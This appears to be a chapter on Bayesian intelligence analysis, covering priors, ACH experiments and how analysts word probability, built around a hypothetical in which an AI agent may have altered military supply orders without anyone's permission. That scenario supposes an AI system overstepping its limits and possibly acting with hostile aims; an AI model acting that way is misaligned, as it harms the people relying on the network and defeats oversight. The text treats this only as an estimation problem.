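Leaving an explanation off the list has the same effect and is harder to notice. Suppose the analyst lists only a state, criminals and a malfunction, at 60, 25 and 15 per cent, and then finds evidence that each would produce only once in a thousand cases. Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it compares the listed explanations only with one another. Schweitzer admitted that his team's list was also incomplete, and recalled the elder von Moltke's remark that the enemy always has three courses open to him and usually takes the fourth. The probabilities of the team's four hypotheses about the Middle East still had to add up to 100 per cent.

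A catch-all hypothesis leaves room for the fourth course, but the analyst can't calculate with it properly because she can't say how probable the discovery would be under an explanation she hasn't thought of. If she reserves 5 per cent for "something else", the discovery could change that figure to anything from zero, if the unknown explanation made the discovery impossible, to 98 per cent, if it made the discovery certain. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives, since a scientist may compare every theory she knows and still not have the true one among them. Lindley describes an ideal scientist who never has to rethink her list because it includes everything, but he concedes that this is rarely practicable.

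The analyst can at least check how well her listed explanations predicted the discovery. If all of them made it very surprising, she should look for another explanation before she divides up the probabilities again. The surprise doesn't prove that her list is incomplete, because any sufficiently detailed log is improbable under every explanation, including the true one.

Evidence that ought to count against a broad hypothesis can also leave its probability almost unchanged. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, imagines a large country threatening a small neighbour. The hypothesis "no invasion" covers both calm and severe pressure short of war. By the time troops move to the border, earlier threats have practically ruled out calm. The troop movements are almost as probable under severe pressure as under invasion, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, although they look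 like an obvious warning in hindsight.

"A state did it" is a broad hypothesis too, because it covers both human hackers and a state-directed agent. Suppose a state would use an agent in only one such operation in 20. Proof that an agent altered the orders is then 20 times as likely if an AI acted on its own as if a state was responsible. Further signs of an agent hardly matter, because they fit a state-directed agent equally well. The arithmetic is sound as long as the analyst has applied the factor of 20. If she simply switches from picturing hackers to picturing a directed agent, she leaves the state's probability unchanged and ignores the best evidence against it.

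### Estimating from no cases

Suppose investigators have established the cause of 1,000 serious incidents and none was an AI acting on its own. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next incident will have this cause by adding 1 to the number of past incidents with this cause and 2 to the total, which gives 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit. If none of *n* incidents had this cause, analysts can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*, which here is 0.3 per cent. This is because, if the true rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no such incident in 1,000 would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent.

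Neither figure is close to one in a million. The colleague would need about a million investigated incidents without an AI case to get that low from Laplace's rule. If he has another reason for his number, he should say what it is.

The formulas build in assumptions about how likely the event is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that a uniform prior, the starting point behind Laplace's rule, treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally probable. It therefore gives a 50 per cent chance that the event happens more than half the time, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event. Another common "noninformative" prior halves the estimate for the 1,000 incidents to 0.05 per cent, and others bring it as close to zero as one likes. The choice of prior has this much effect because the data contain no occurrences,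 and it would barely matter if they contained plenty.

Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8 per cent. But the old agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. Winkler and colleagues took that as their starting average and assumed a 95 per cent chance that the new risk was below 0.75 per cent. The upper limit then fell to 0.11 per cent, and the estimate for the next patient was 0.022 per cent. An analyst of AI agents has no older product with a known risk to start from. She can still follow their advice to state what she knows and show the whole range of rates she considers possible, instead of using a formula to avoid doing so.

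### Which incidents to count

The figure of 1,000 incidents also depends on which incidents the analyst counts. Many may date from before AI agents could break into anything, so it is no surprise that agents caused none of those. If she leaves them out, she has fewer but better comparisons. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone can't show which class is right.

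All the counts in the next table are invented, and no class contains an AI case. The estimates come from Laplace's rule, and the fourth column applies the ratio of 3.2 from the evidence in the supply network.

| Incidents counted | Number | Prior | After the evidence | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer faults and intrusions in the armed forces | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% | none |
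| Serious incidents with a known cause | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | none |
| The same, since agents became capable of such work | 50 | 1.9% | 5.9% | very unlikely |
| The same, on networks that an agent could reach | 8 | 10% | 26% | unlikely |

In every row, an AI acting on its own is less likely than not, so the analyst can report this without settling the dispute. She has to defend a reference class before she can choose between "unlikely" and something much stronger. The narrowest class resembles the incident most closely, but it has only eight cases, so nearly all of its 10 per cent comes from Laplace's formula. The broadest class gives a very small number because it includes thousands of printer faults.

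She could instead look at all cases in which an agent did something nobody had permitted, whether or not it caused a security incident. Real frequencies would be better than an invented prior, but she would still have to judge how many such agents could end up inside a supply network.

### When nobody looks for AI cases

The absence of recorded AI cases is evidence against the AI explanation only if investigators would have recognised such a case. Analysts may think the explanation too improbable to check. They then never record an AI as the cause, and later analysts take the lack of recorded cases as proof that the explanation is improbable.

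The rule of three shows how serious this circularity is. If investigators recognise every AI case, finding none in 1,000 cases puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.3 per cent. If they recognise one in ten, the limit is 3 divided by 100, or 3 per cent. If they recognise one in a hundred, it is 30 per cent. If they never recognise any, they would find none whatever the true rate, so the files would provide no evidence about it.

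The objection removes support for a low prior but doesn't support a high one. An analyst who can't rely on the files has to use what else she knows, such as what agents can do and how many have access to sensitive networks. Other people may also discover cases without her help. A developer may find a runaway agent in its own records, or logistics staff may admit that they had set one to work on late orders. But engineers may equally file such a case under "malfunction".

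An agency could test the objection by drawing 100 closed cases at random and investigating them again with specific AI versions on the list. It should also exclude incidents with no established cause from the total, because they are not evidence that AI was absent.

The same circularity can affect how an analyst handles a single report. By the start of 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none. Zlotnick observed that an analyst might have doubted later refugee reports because he couldn't believe the Soviet Union would be foolish enough to send missiles. He would then be counting his prior twice, once as the starting odds and again as a reason to distrust the source.

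In the logistics case, an engineer's report with a ratio of 20 would raise a prior of 1 per cent to 17 per cent. If the analyst cut the ratio to 2 because the engineer's story sounded far-fetched, the report would raise it only to 2 per cent. In his earlier article, Zlotnick suggested setting aside whether such a report is true and asking how much more likely someone would be to make it if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. With that method, a hundred reports could still count for more than one.

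### The case for a low prior

The risk of false alarms is a good argument for keeping the prior low. Suppose 10,000 serious incidents occur in a year and an AI acting on its own causes ten of them. Investigators have a test that detects nine of those ten but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other incidents, or about 200. Only nine of the 209 alarms, about 4 per cent, are genuine, so a defence secretary who received them all would soon stop reading them.

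A second test with the same error rates would leave about eight genuine alarms and four false ones, if its errors were independent of the first test's. The low prior is therefore a reason for the analyst to demand independent confirmation before she raises an alarm, but not a reason to skip the first test.

When a condition is very rare, a positive result can be more likely false than true, even if the test has never given a false alarm. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate had been zero, as the record suggested, she would certainly have had it. Using information about the test and advice from medical experts, they estimated the rate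 at one in 14,000 and calculated a 5.3 per cent probability that she had the disorder.

They also showed that a cautious estimate of the error rate can mislead. The rule of three gives a higher limit for the false-positive rate, which seems safer, but using it would have cut the baby's probability of being ill to under 2 per cent. In the same way, an analyst who deliberately overstates the error rate of a test for AI involvement will understate the chance that an AI was responsible.

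A government whose hackers have been caught may find it convenient to say that an AI agent escaped its control. Suppose it would say so 80 per cent of the time if that were true, and 50 per cent of the time if it had ordered the attack. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in favour of an escape over an ordered attack. The government could also plant supporting evidence, such as an agent's working notes with the operator's instructions removed. If analysts become known for accepting this story, more intelligence services will prepare it in advance.

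This is a strong reason to distrust evidence that a state could have produced, but it belongs in the likelihood ratio. An analyst who has already reduced the ratio because the notes may be fake should not lower the prior for the same reason. The prior should be low only to the extent that AI systems seldom cause such incidents on their own. The false-alarm calculation can't show how often they do, because it assumed ten cases a year from the start.

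### The CIA's Bayesian trials

The CIA began experimenting with calculations like these in 1967. Its analysts drew on experiments at the University of Michigan, where students judged whether a box held mostly red or mostly blue poker chips. Zlotnick reports that the students changed their minds too slowly. Other subjects, who assessed invented reports about the danger of war, typically gave odds of 2 to 1 in favour of war when their own likelihood ratios implied 19 to 1. The CIA hoped to correct this by having analysts judge each item separately and using a formula to combine their judgments.

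Zlotnick's first completed test was a retrospective analysis of the months before the Cuban missile crisis. It started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba, something it had never done for any foreign country. By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against, which supported the estimate the agencies had published. By the end of the first week of October they were even. The evidence often conflicted. Friction between Havana and Moscow counted slightly against the missile hypothesis, while a Cuban's boast that his country would be "the buckle" in a belt of bases counted slightly for it, and with Zlotnick's reliability ratings the two nearly cancel out.

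Nine months of what Zlotnick called massive intelligence collection thus had a combined likelihood ratio of about ten. If the analysts had started at 10,000 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left them at 1,000 to 1 against shortly before photographs confirmed the missiles. Zlotnick recognised that the starting odds would dominate the conclusion whenever there were few independent pieces of evidence, and he expected this to happen more often than not. He suggested that an analyst in that case might report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds. For the altered orders, she could write that the evidence had roughly tripled the odds that an AI was acting on its own, which colleagues with very different priors could accept. The replay is weak evidence for the method, because the people who chose its ratios in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended.

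Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial in September 1969 that avoided hindsight by asking six senior CIA analysts to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China within the month. Their initial figures ran from 20 to 85 per cent. Each week they gave a fresh intuitive estimate and also judged how probable recent events would be with and without an impending attack. No attack came, and the Bayesian figures calculated from these judgements had stayed below the intuitive ones throughout for every analyst except the one who had started at 85 per cent.

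Fisk judged the Bayesian figures better in retrospect but did not claim that the method produced better forecasts in general. He was right not to, because any procedure that lowered everyone's estimates would have passed the same test. He saw more value in the record it left of how each analyst weighed the evidence. One analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as strong evidence against war. Before the trial, nobody could have traced their disagreement to that visit.

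From 1974 to 1976 the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method in regular reports on Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East. Schweitzer found that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than analysts' intuition did. But they had correctly predicted only non-events, and he thought their predictive value would be hard to judge until one of the feared events happened. Zlotnick had foreseen this difficulty. The status quo usually continues, so researchers need many trials to collect a few surprises. None of the live trials involved an explanation with a very low prior that turned out to be true, which is the case that matters most here.

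Schweitzer also set conditions that the logistics incident would hardly meet. The method needed distinct outcomes, a steady supply of relevant data and events that give preliminary signs, and his version was too cumbersome for a crisis. Some analysts also occasionally adjusted their numbers to get the result they wanted when the reports identified them with their own trend lines. Schweitzer largely stopped this by moving the names from the Bayesian charts to a separate chart of hunches.

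The trials lapsed despite interest from senior officials. Marchio's 2026 history, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had asked for betting odds. The Office of Political Research published a handbook of Bayesian analysis in June 1975. But many analysts remained sceptical, managers had to find time for training while demand for ordinary reports grew, and the new methods needed more information than analysts normally had. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* (2014) describes a CIA employee who took a statistics course that covered Bayesian analysis and found no support for using any of it when he returned to his office.

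In 1980 a CIA advisory panel found that analysts made little use of quantitative statistical methods, partly because the agency put so much weight on current reporting. It also found that nobody was responsible for developing analytic methods. Heuer worked in the division that ran some of the quantitative projects. Marchio quotes him recalling decades later that the division had done "some very good and interesting quantitative work" but, as far as he could tell, had no lasting effect on the agency's methods.

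## Experiments on whether the techniques improve judgment

In 1999 Heuer called ACH a "proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues knew of only one experiment on it when they wrote *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). In that experiment, ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. Researchers have run several more since. In the one most like the defence secretary's question, working analysts chose among four explanations and knew how common each was.

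### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested ACH on 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. In the exercise, a government has captured a man at random in an invented region called Zuma and wants to know which of four tribes he belongs to. The Acanda make up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The analysts also learned twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. He had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could ignore deception. Half of the analysts, selected at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it in the exercise. The other half worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

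If the facts are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46 per cent for the Conda, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda. About a third of each group picked the Conda, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
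| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. The five-point gap between them may be due to chance. An experiment with 25 people in each group would detect a real, medium-sized difference only about four times in ten. Even so, ACH is unlikely to have helped much in this exercise, because the confidence interval ran from an average error 2 points smaller with ACH to one 11 points larger.

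The difference in the use of population shares is much too big to be due to chance. Those shares are the priors in this exercise, and ACH has no step for including them. Leaving them out distorts judgments about the rarest tribe most. Dividing each correct probability by the tribe's share of the population shows what the twelve facts alone would imply. The Acanda and the Conda come out about equal, at roughly a third each, but the Acanda are so rare that their correct probability is only 8 per cent. An analyst who read the evidence perfectly but ignored the population shares would have made the Acanda about four times too probable. The AI explanation came first in the matrix of altered orders partly because that matrix also left out priors.

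*Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends that teams responding to computer incidents use a repeated form of ACH to guard against several biases, including the base-rate fallacy, the neglect of priors. Judging by the evidence from Zuma, a team that adopted ordinary ACH to counter this fallacy would probably make it worse, unless it added a step for priors.

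### Probabilities that add up to 177 per cent

The captive belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. In both groups they added up to far more, though the difference between the groups could again have been due to chance. The analysts also gave probabilities that he was hostile (Acanda or Conda) or friendly (Bango or Dengo), and those two figures added up to almost exactly 100, so the same people gave the separate tribes much more probability in total than they gave the pairs.

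Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. It appears when the evidence fits three or more explanations and people judge each one separately. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* points out that ACH has no check against it and does not even make the probabilities explicit. When undergraduates separately estimated the chance of terrorism by Al Qaeda and by everyone else, their two figures totalled 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole.

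For the altered orders, the probability analysts give the AI explanation may therefore depend on how the list is laid out. If the list omits AI, its probability has to come under "something else", and analysts will probably give that entry too little. If the list has three versions of the AI explanation and an analyst judges each one afresh, she will probably give them too much in total. If she would put an AI acting on its own at 2 per cent as a single entry, the same inflation as in the ACH group would bring her separate estimates to a total of nearly 4 per cent, although she had learned nothing new. This is another reason for her to settle the total first and then divide it among the versions.

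However, naming an alternative doesn't always change people's minds. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes experiments in which participants played expert witnesses and judged whether a statement was credible, after reading a letter from the side that had hired them. Sauerland and colleagues gave participants three alternative scenarios to consider, but this did not reduce their leaning towards that side. Arbiyah and colleagues gave some participants an alternative scenario before they read the case file, and these participants judged the case no differently from the others. Participants in these experiments were rating a witness rather than dividing probability among causes, so the results are only indirect evidence about intelligence work. Still, they suggest that adding a column for AI may not be enough to make analysts take that explanation seriously.

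### Correcting and averaging the answers

Some of the errors can be corrected after the analysts have finished. One correction moves the four figures to the nearest set that adds up to 100, so that 20, 30, 40 and 30 become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error in the Zuma answers from 23 points to 15 and removed nearly all the difference between the groups. Dividing each figure by the total did slightly better, cutting the error to 13 points. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9 points, and most of the gain came from combining the first two or three people.

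These gains are weak evidence that the analysts knew something, because averaging random answers reduced the error about as much. Random answers average out at about 25 per cent for each tribe, and answering 25 per cent for all four would have given an error of only 13.5 points. Better evidence is that larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately than smaller ones, which was not true of random answers.

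An analyst who ignored all twelve facts and copied the population shares would have had an average error of 9.5 points, about the same as for the estimates of 50 analysts after correction and averaging. He would have wrongly named the Dengo, the most numerous tribe, but his probabilities would have been far better than a typical participant's. An analyst could not do this for the altered orders, because there are no agreed shares to copy.

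Neither the correction nor averaging helps much when an explanation is missing or extremely improbable. The correction leaves an unlisted explanation at zero. When probabilities are very small, the result of averaging depends heavily on the formula. The analyst's two colleagues put the prior for an AI acting on its own at one in a hundred and one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 200, and barely depends on how small the second figure is. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is one in 10,000. The Zuma exercise does not show which average to use here, because its lowest correct probability was 8 per cent.

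A more elaborate scheme gives extra weight to analysts whose probabilities add up properly, on the theory that coherent people are also more accurate. It did no better than equal weights in the Zuma exercise. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found support for the idea in general, but also found that it sometimes makes the combined answer less accurate.

Agencies might instead try to improve analysts' reasoning with Bayes' rule. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin compared ACH with a procedure that breaks Bayes' rule into separate parts. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence. The second failure would matter in the supply network, where several reports may come from one log.

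Teaching people to arrange the numbers has worked better. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports an experiment in which 43 analysts solved similar sets of problems before and after a short lesson on laying out cases as counts on a branching tree. After the lesson, their probabilities came closer to summing correctly and to matching Bayes' rule. The second test followed immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasted. It also can't show whether analysts would reason this way when nobody supplied the numbers.

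Analysts may not need to do such calculations alone. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) recommended that they know enough about formal methods to recognise what kind of problem they have and discuss it with a specialist.

### First impressions and the battleship *Iowa*

ACH is supposed to stop an early clue, such as Monday's toolkit code, from dominating the rest of the evidence. Cheikes and colleagues tested this in an experiment that Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published in a journal. The 24 participants worked for a large research corporation. Half had worked as intelligence analysts, with a median of nine and a half years' experience.

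Participants had to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the American battleship *Iowa*. Nobody has conclusively established its cause. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15. The researchers chose the items so that the first two batches favoured the ramming and the planted device, while the whole set favoured the spark. After each batch, participants divided 100 points among the three causes. Half of them also filled in an ACH matrix as they read.

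After the fourth batch, both groups still rated ramming highest, at 36 points among those who used ACH and 43 among those who did not. The spark had gained about nine points with ACH and lost about two without it, but individual answers varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. Participants did not always share the researchers' view of how strong each item was, so some may have had good reason to keep favouring ramming.

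Participants showed confirmation bias mainly by giving more weight to evidence for whatever they already believed. They misread which way evidence pointed in only 14 of 984 possible cases. Cheikes and colleagues measured the bias by correlating participants' confidence in a cause with their ratings of the next batch of evidence about it. Among people with no analytic experience, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among former and current analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference well within the range of chance.

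ACH seems to have helped novices but not the people it was designed for. The finding about novices comes from comparing seven people with five, which is very little evidence for any conclusion. The ACH users also rated each item as it arrived, while the others rated them at the end. Cheikes and colleagues saw no sign that this difference affected the result, but they could check only among the experienced participants.

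The *Iowa* experiment followed one by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, in which pairs of army intelligence analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. Cheikes and colleagues report that the analysts tended to grow more confident in their first answer, whatever it was, and sometimes dismissed contrary evidence as deliberate deception. This is a danger in the logistics case, where deception is plausible. An analyst who had already settled on a foreign state could sound careful while dismissing a developer's record of a strayed agent as something the state had planted.

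Whitesmith tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the UK government teaches its analysts, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, she found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or serial-position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes the conclusion. When her participants judged whether information was credible, the possibility that someone was lying influenced them most.

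### The defenders' reply

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* disputes the claim, often made by managers who train analysts in these techniques, that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. It also disputes the assumption that analysts without a technique must be relying on flawed intuition. The Zuma exercise supports the second criticism. Of the 25 analysts who had not yet studied ACH, 20 reorganised the data and invented some way of scoring it. Fourteen of them drew a matrix laid out like Heuer's. The case that ACH does harm is weaker, since most of the differences against it were small enough to be due to chance. The main exception is its effect on the use of priors.

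Defenders can also say, with some justification, that nobody has tested the method properly because analysts don't follow it. Only five of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The British defence ministry's own handbook also changes the method, by having analysts score how probable each item would be under each explanation, from 0 to 4, and add up the scores. An explanation then loses at most four points for an item that all but rules it out, and other items can easily make up the difference. But the version analysts use is the one worth testing, because that is what an agency gets when it mandates ACH.

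Heuer's argument that the matrix is useful as a record could hold even if ACH did not improve accuracy. Dhami and colleagues could compare the conclusion with the written working for all 25 analysts who used ACH, but for only 16 of those who did not. Nine of the 25 ACH conclusions did not match the analyst's own matrix, while all 16 of the other conclusions matched the working. A defence secretary's adviser who assumed the matrix explained the conclusion would therefore have been wrong in more than a third of cases. A supervisor who compared the two could at least have asked the analyst to explain the mismatch, which is harder when there is no written working.

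Heuer also thought the matrix would help colleagues discuss their disagreements without making them personal. There is little evidence either way. Convertino and colleagues gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students, and confirmation bias appeared throughout, most strongly when the members of a group started with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. But the result supports putting people with different views in the same group.

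Finally, real analysts never receive a complete list of explanations with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should do better on a neat problem than on a messy one, so its failure in Zuma is a bad sign for its use elsewhere. Whitesmith's *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools the results of many experiments, gives them some support. It finds no compelling evidence that the order of evidence biases intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of judgment. How much the order matters probably does depend on the amount of information, reliance on memory and whether people must account for their answers.

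Their answer is convincing about weighing evidence, but less so about finding explanations. The exercise supplies the four tribes, so analysts have nothing to do in the first step of ACH, listing possible explanations, which is where an AI explanation is most likely to be missed. ACH did help analysts prepare carefully in Zuma. More of its users considered all the evidence and checked their assumptions. They were also much better at judging which facts were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But those who rated the facts well gave no more accurate probabilities than those who rated them badly, perhaps because ACH has only a crude rule for combining the evidence.

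Agencies could settle some of this by comparing analyses done with and without the techniques on real problems, but Artner and colleagues found no agency that routinely did this. The field evidence for pooling forecasts is somewhat better. US agencies set up a classified prediction market, in which analysts gave probabilities for future events and could see the combined estimate. Its forecasts were more accurate than those analysts produced on the same questions in the usual way. Mandel (2019), who favours pooling, still advised readers to be "somewhat skeptical" both that the market was really more accurate and that the wisdom of the crowd was the reason.

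Training in forecasting has a longer record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by a modest 6 to 11 per cent on the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. The training would probably help the analyst less with this question than with ordinary ones, because forecasters can check their answers when the date arrives, while the cause of the altered orders may stay in dispute for years.

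### Causes with no earlier case

None of these experiments tested how people judge an explanation without precedent. The rarest tribe in Zuma made up one person in 20, and the analysts had that figure. In the *Iowa* experiment, participants had all three causes from the start, and each was one that an accident investigator would think of. Nobody had to estimate a prior for a cause that had never occurred, or notice that such a cause was missing from the list.

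Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving analysts files on 20 invented incidents, one of which had a cause that appears in no earlier case. Half the analysts would use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Within each half, some would get a list of possible causes that named the new one, and others a list that offered only "something else". The researchers would then count how many analysts correctly identified the new cause and how many blamed it for any of the other 19 incidents. They would need both counts because a technique that made analysts suspicious of anything strange would do well on the first.

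## How probability and confidence are stated, and what decision-makers do with them

On Thursday the analyst must put her judgment into words for the defence secretary. She now gives a state 62 per cent, criminals 22, an unlisted explanation 10, malfunction 4 and an AI acting on its own 2. For the last figure, she gave equal weight to her colleagues' priors of one in a hundred and one in a million, because she thinks either could be right. The evidence roughly tripled their average, to about 1.6 per cent, and she rounded up.

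### Drafting the judgment

Her first draft reads, "A state likely altered the orders. Our confidence in this judgment is moderate." It satisfies Directive 203, but "likely" leaves 20 to 45 per cent for all the other explanations together, and the secretary can't tell how she divided it or whether she considered an AI at all. If a developer later finds records of an AI agent that strayed, the secretary won't know whether his analysts had weighed that possibility and doubted it or had missed it.

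So she adds, "There is almost no chance that an AI system acting on its own altered the orders." The term fits her estimate of 2 per cent, but it would also fit 4 per cent. She also wants to distinguish a hostile AI from one that merely acted without authorisation. On her earlier figures, the hostile case makes up about one part in 400 of that 2 per cent, which is a probability of about one in 20,000. The directive has no term for anything below 1 per cent, so she would have to write "almost no chance" again, and the secretary would see no difference between the two probabilities.

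The UN climate panel's scale includes "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1 per cent. She could use that term to distinguish the two AI claims, but it would cover both one in 200 and one in 100,000, so she needs numbers for very small probabilities.

A colleague suggests writing, "We cannot rule out an AI acting on its own." The same is true of every explanation with a probability above zero, so the sentence doesn't help the secretary judge how likely this one is. It would mainly protect the analysts if an AI turned out to be responsible.

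### What a confidence level measures

The word "moderate" in the first draft is harder to interpret than "likely" because it doesn't correspond to a number. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser object that official definitions of confidence combine the number of sources, gaps in knowledge, possible deception and the strength of inferences without saying how to put them on one scale. Some of these factors matter only indirectly, since one decisive source can justify a firm judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report separately on the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information might change the judgment.

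Friedman and Zeckhauser use "reliability" to mean the extent to which a judgment rests on the evidence of the case rather than on the analyst's prior. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease because the disease is rare, or because she has had a long series of negative tests. The probability could be the same, but he knows much about this patient only in the second case. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring the difference by asking what the analyst would have concluded if she had started with every explanation equally probable. With five entries on the list, an AI acting on its own would have started at 20 per cent. If the evidence still raised its odds by the same factor of about three, it would have ended at 44 per cent instead of 2. Her low figure therefore comes almost entirely from the prior, and on this measure her confidence should be low.

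A disputed prior does not have to lower confidence in every judgment in a paper. After considering the evidence, one colleague puts the probability of the AI explanation at about 3 per cent and the other at about one in 300,000. Both figures are well below 20 per cent, so the analyst can claim high confidence that the explanation is at best "very unlikely" while admitting low confidence in anything more exact. Agencies can also agree on a judgment but differ in their confidence in it, as US agencies did over the illnesses known as Havana syndrome.

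A developer's record with the likelihood ratio of 500 used earlier would raise her estimate from 2 per cent to about 91 per cent. If she could get that record by Monday, she should tell the secretary so before he decides anything irreversible.

Friedman and Zeckhauser use two American decisions to show why these distinctions matter. In 2007 CIA analysts were virtually certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was a military facility. But they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme, so the agency's director told President Bush with only low confidence that the reactor was part of one. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing weapons material, so waiting carried little risk. In the search for Osama bin Laden, officials' estimates of the probability that he was in the Abbottabad compound included 60 and 95 per cent. President Obama first asked for more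 intelligence collection. The evidence was weaker than at al-Kibar, but he acted in spring 2011, when the CIA had run out of ways to learn more and further delay offered little benefit.

They then tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 students at the US National War College, mostly mid-career military officers, short descriptions of a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They varied the probability that the intelligence was right and each of the three aspects of confidence. All four affected the students' answers. On a seven-point scale, support for gathering more information averaged 4.3 when analysts agreed and expected to learn little more. It averaged 5.0 when they disagreed, and 5.2 or 5.3 when they thought their assessment could change, whether or not they agreed.

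In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each of the three aspects of confidence from 1 to 5. They gave all three the same rating only 17 per cent of the time, so a single level such as "moderate" would usually have hidden differences between them. The officers' experiment is less useful for an AI explanation because it typically used probabilities of 60 or 75 per cent. It can't show whether anyone would take a 2 per cent possibility more seriously on learning that the figure could soon change.

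The analyst's next draft uses these distinctions and keeps to the directive's rule against putting likelihood and confidence in one sentence:

> A state likely (55–80 per cent) altered the orders. There is almost no chance (about 1 in 50) that an AI system did so without anyone's permission. The chance that an AI system did so without permission and had hostile aims is about 1 in 20,000. We have low confidence in the AI figures because they depend mainly on how rare we assume such events to be. Records we have requested from AI developers could change the assessment within days.

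This is much longer than "likely a state, moderate confidence", and someone writing a one-page summary will be tempted to cut everything after the first sentence.

### How readers interpret the words

Putting the official numerical range in brackets after a probability term is worthwhile because it brings readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 volunteers eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and the volunteers gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. Without guidance, their ranges overlapped the official ones by an average of 32 per cent. When the official range appeared in brackets after the term, the overlap rose to 66 per cent.

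In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) thought the scoring was too harsh. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75 per cent scored only 60 out of 100, although her whole range lay within the official 55–80. They rescored the answers by how much of each reader's range fell inside the official one.

| What readers saw | Average agreement with the official range |
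|---|---|
| The term alone | 51% |
| The term, with a link to the official table | 60% |
| The term, with its range on hovering the cursor | 60% |
| The term, with its range in brackets | 82% |

A table of definitions at the back of the paper therefore helps only a little, partly because people rarely look at it. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on climate reports in which readers opened the table about one time in eight. Readers' agreement with the official meanings ranged from 56 per cent for "unlikely" to 67 per cent for "likely".

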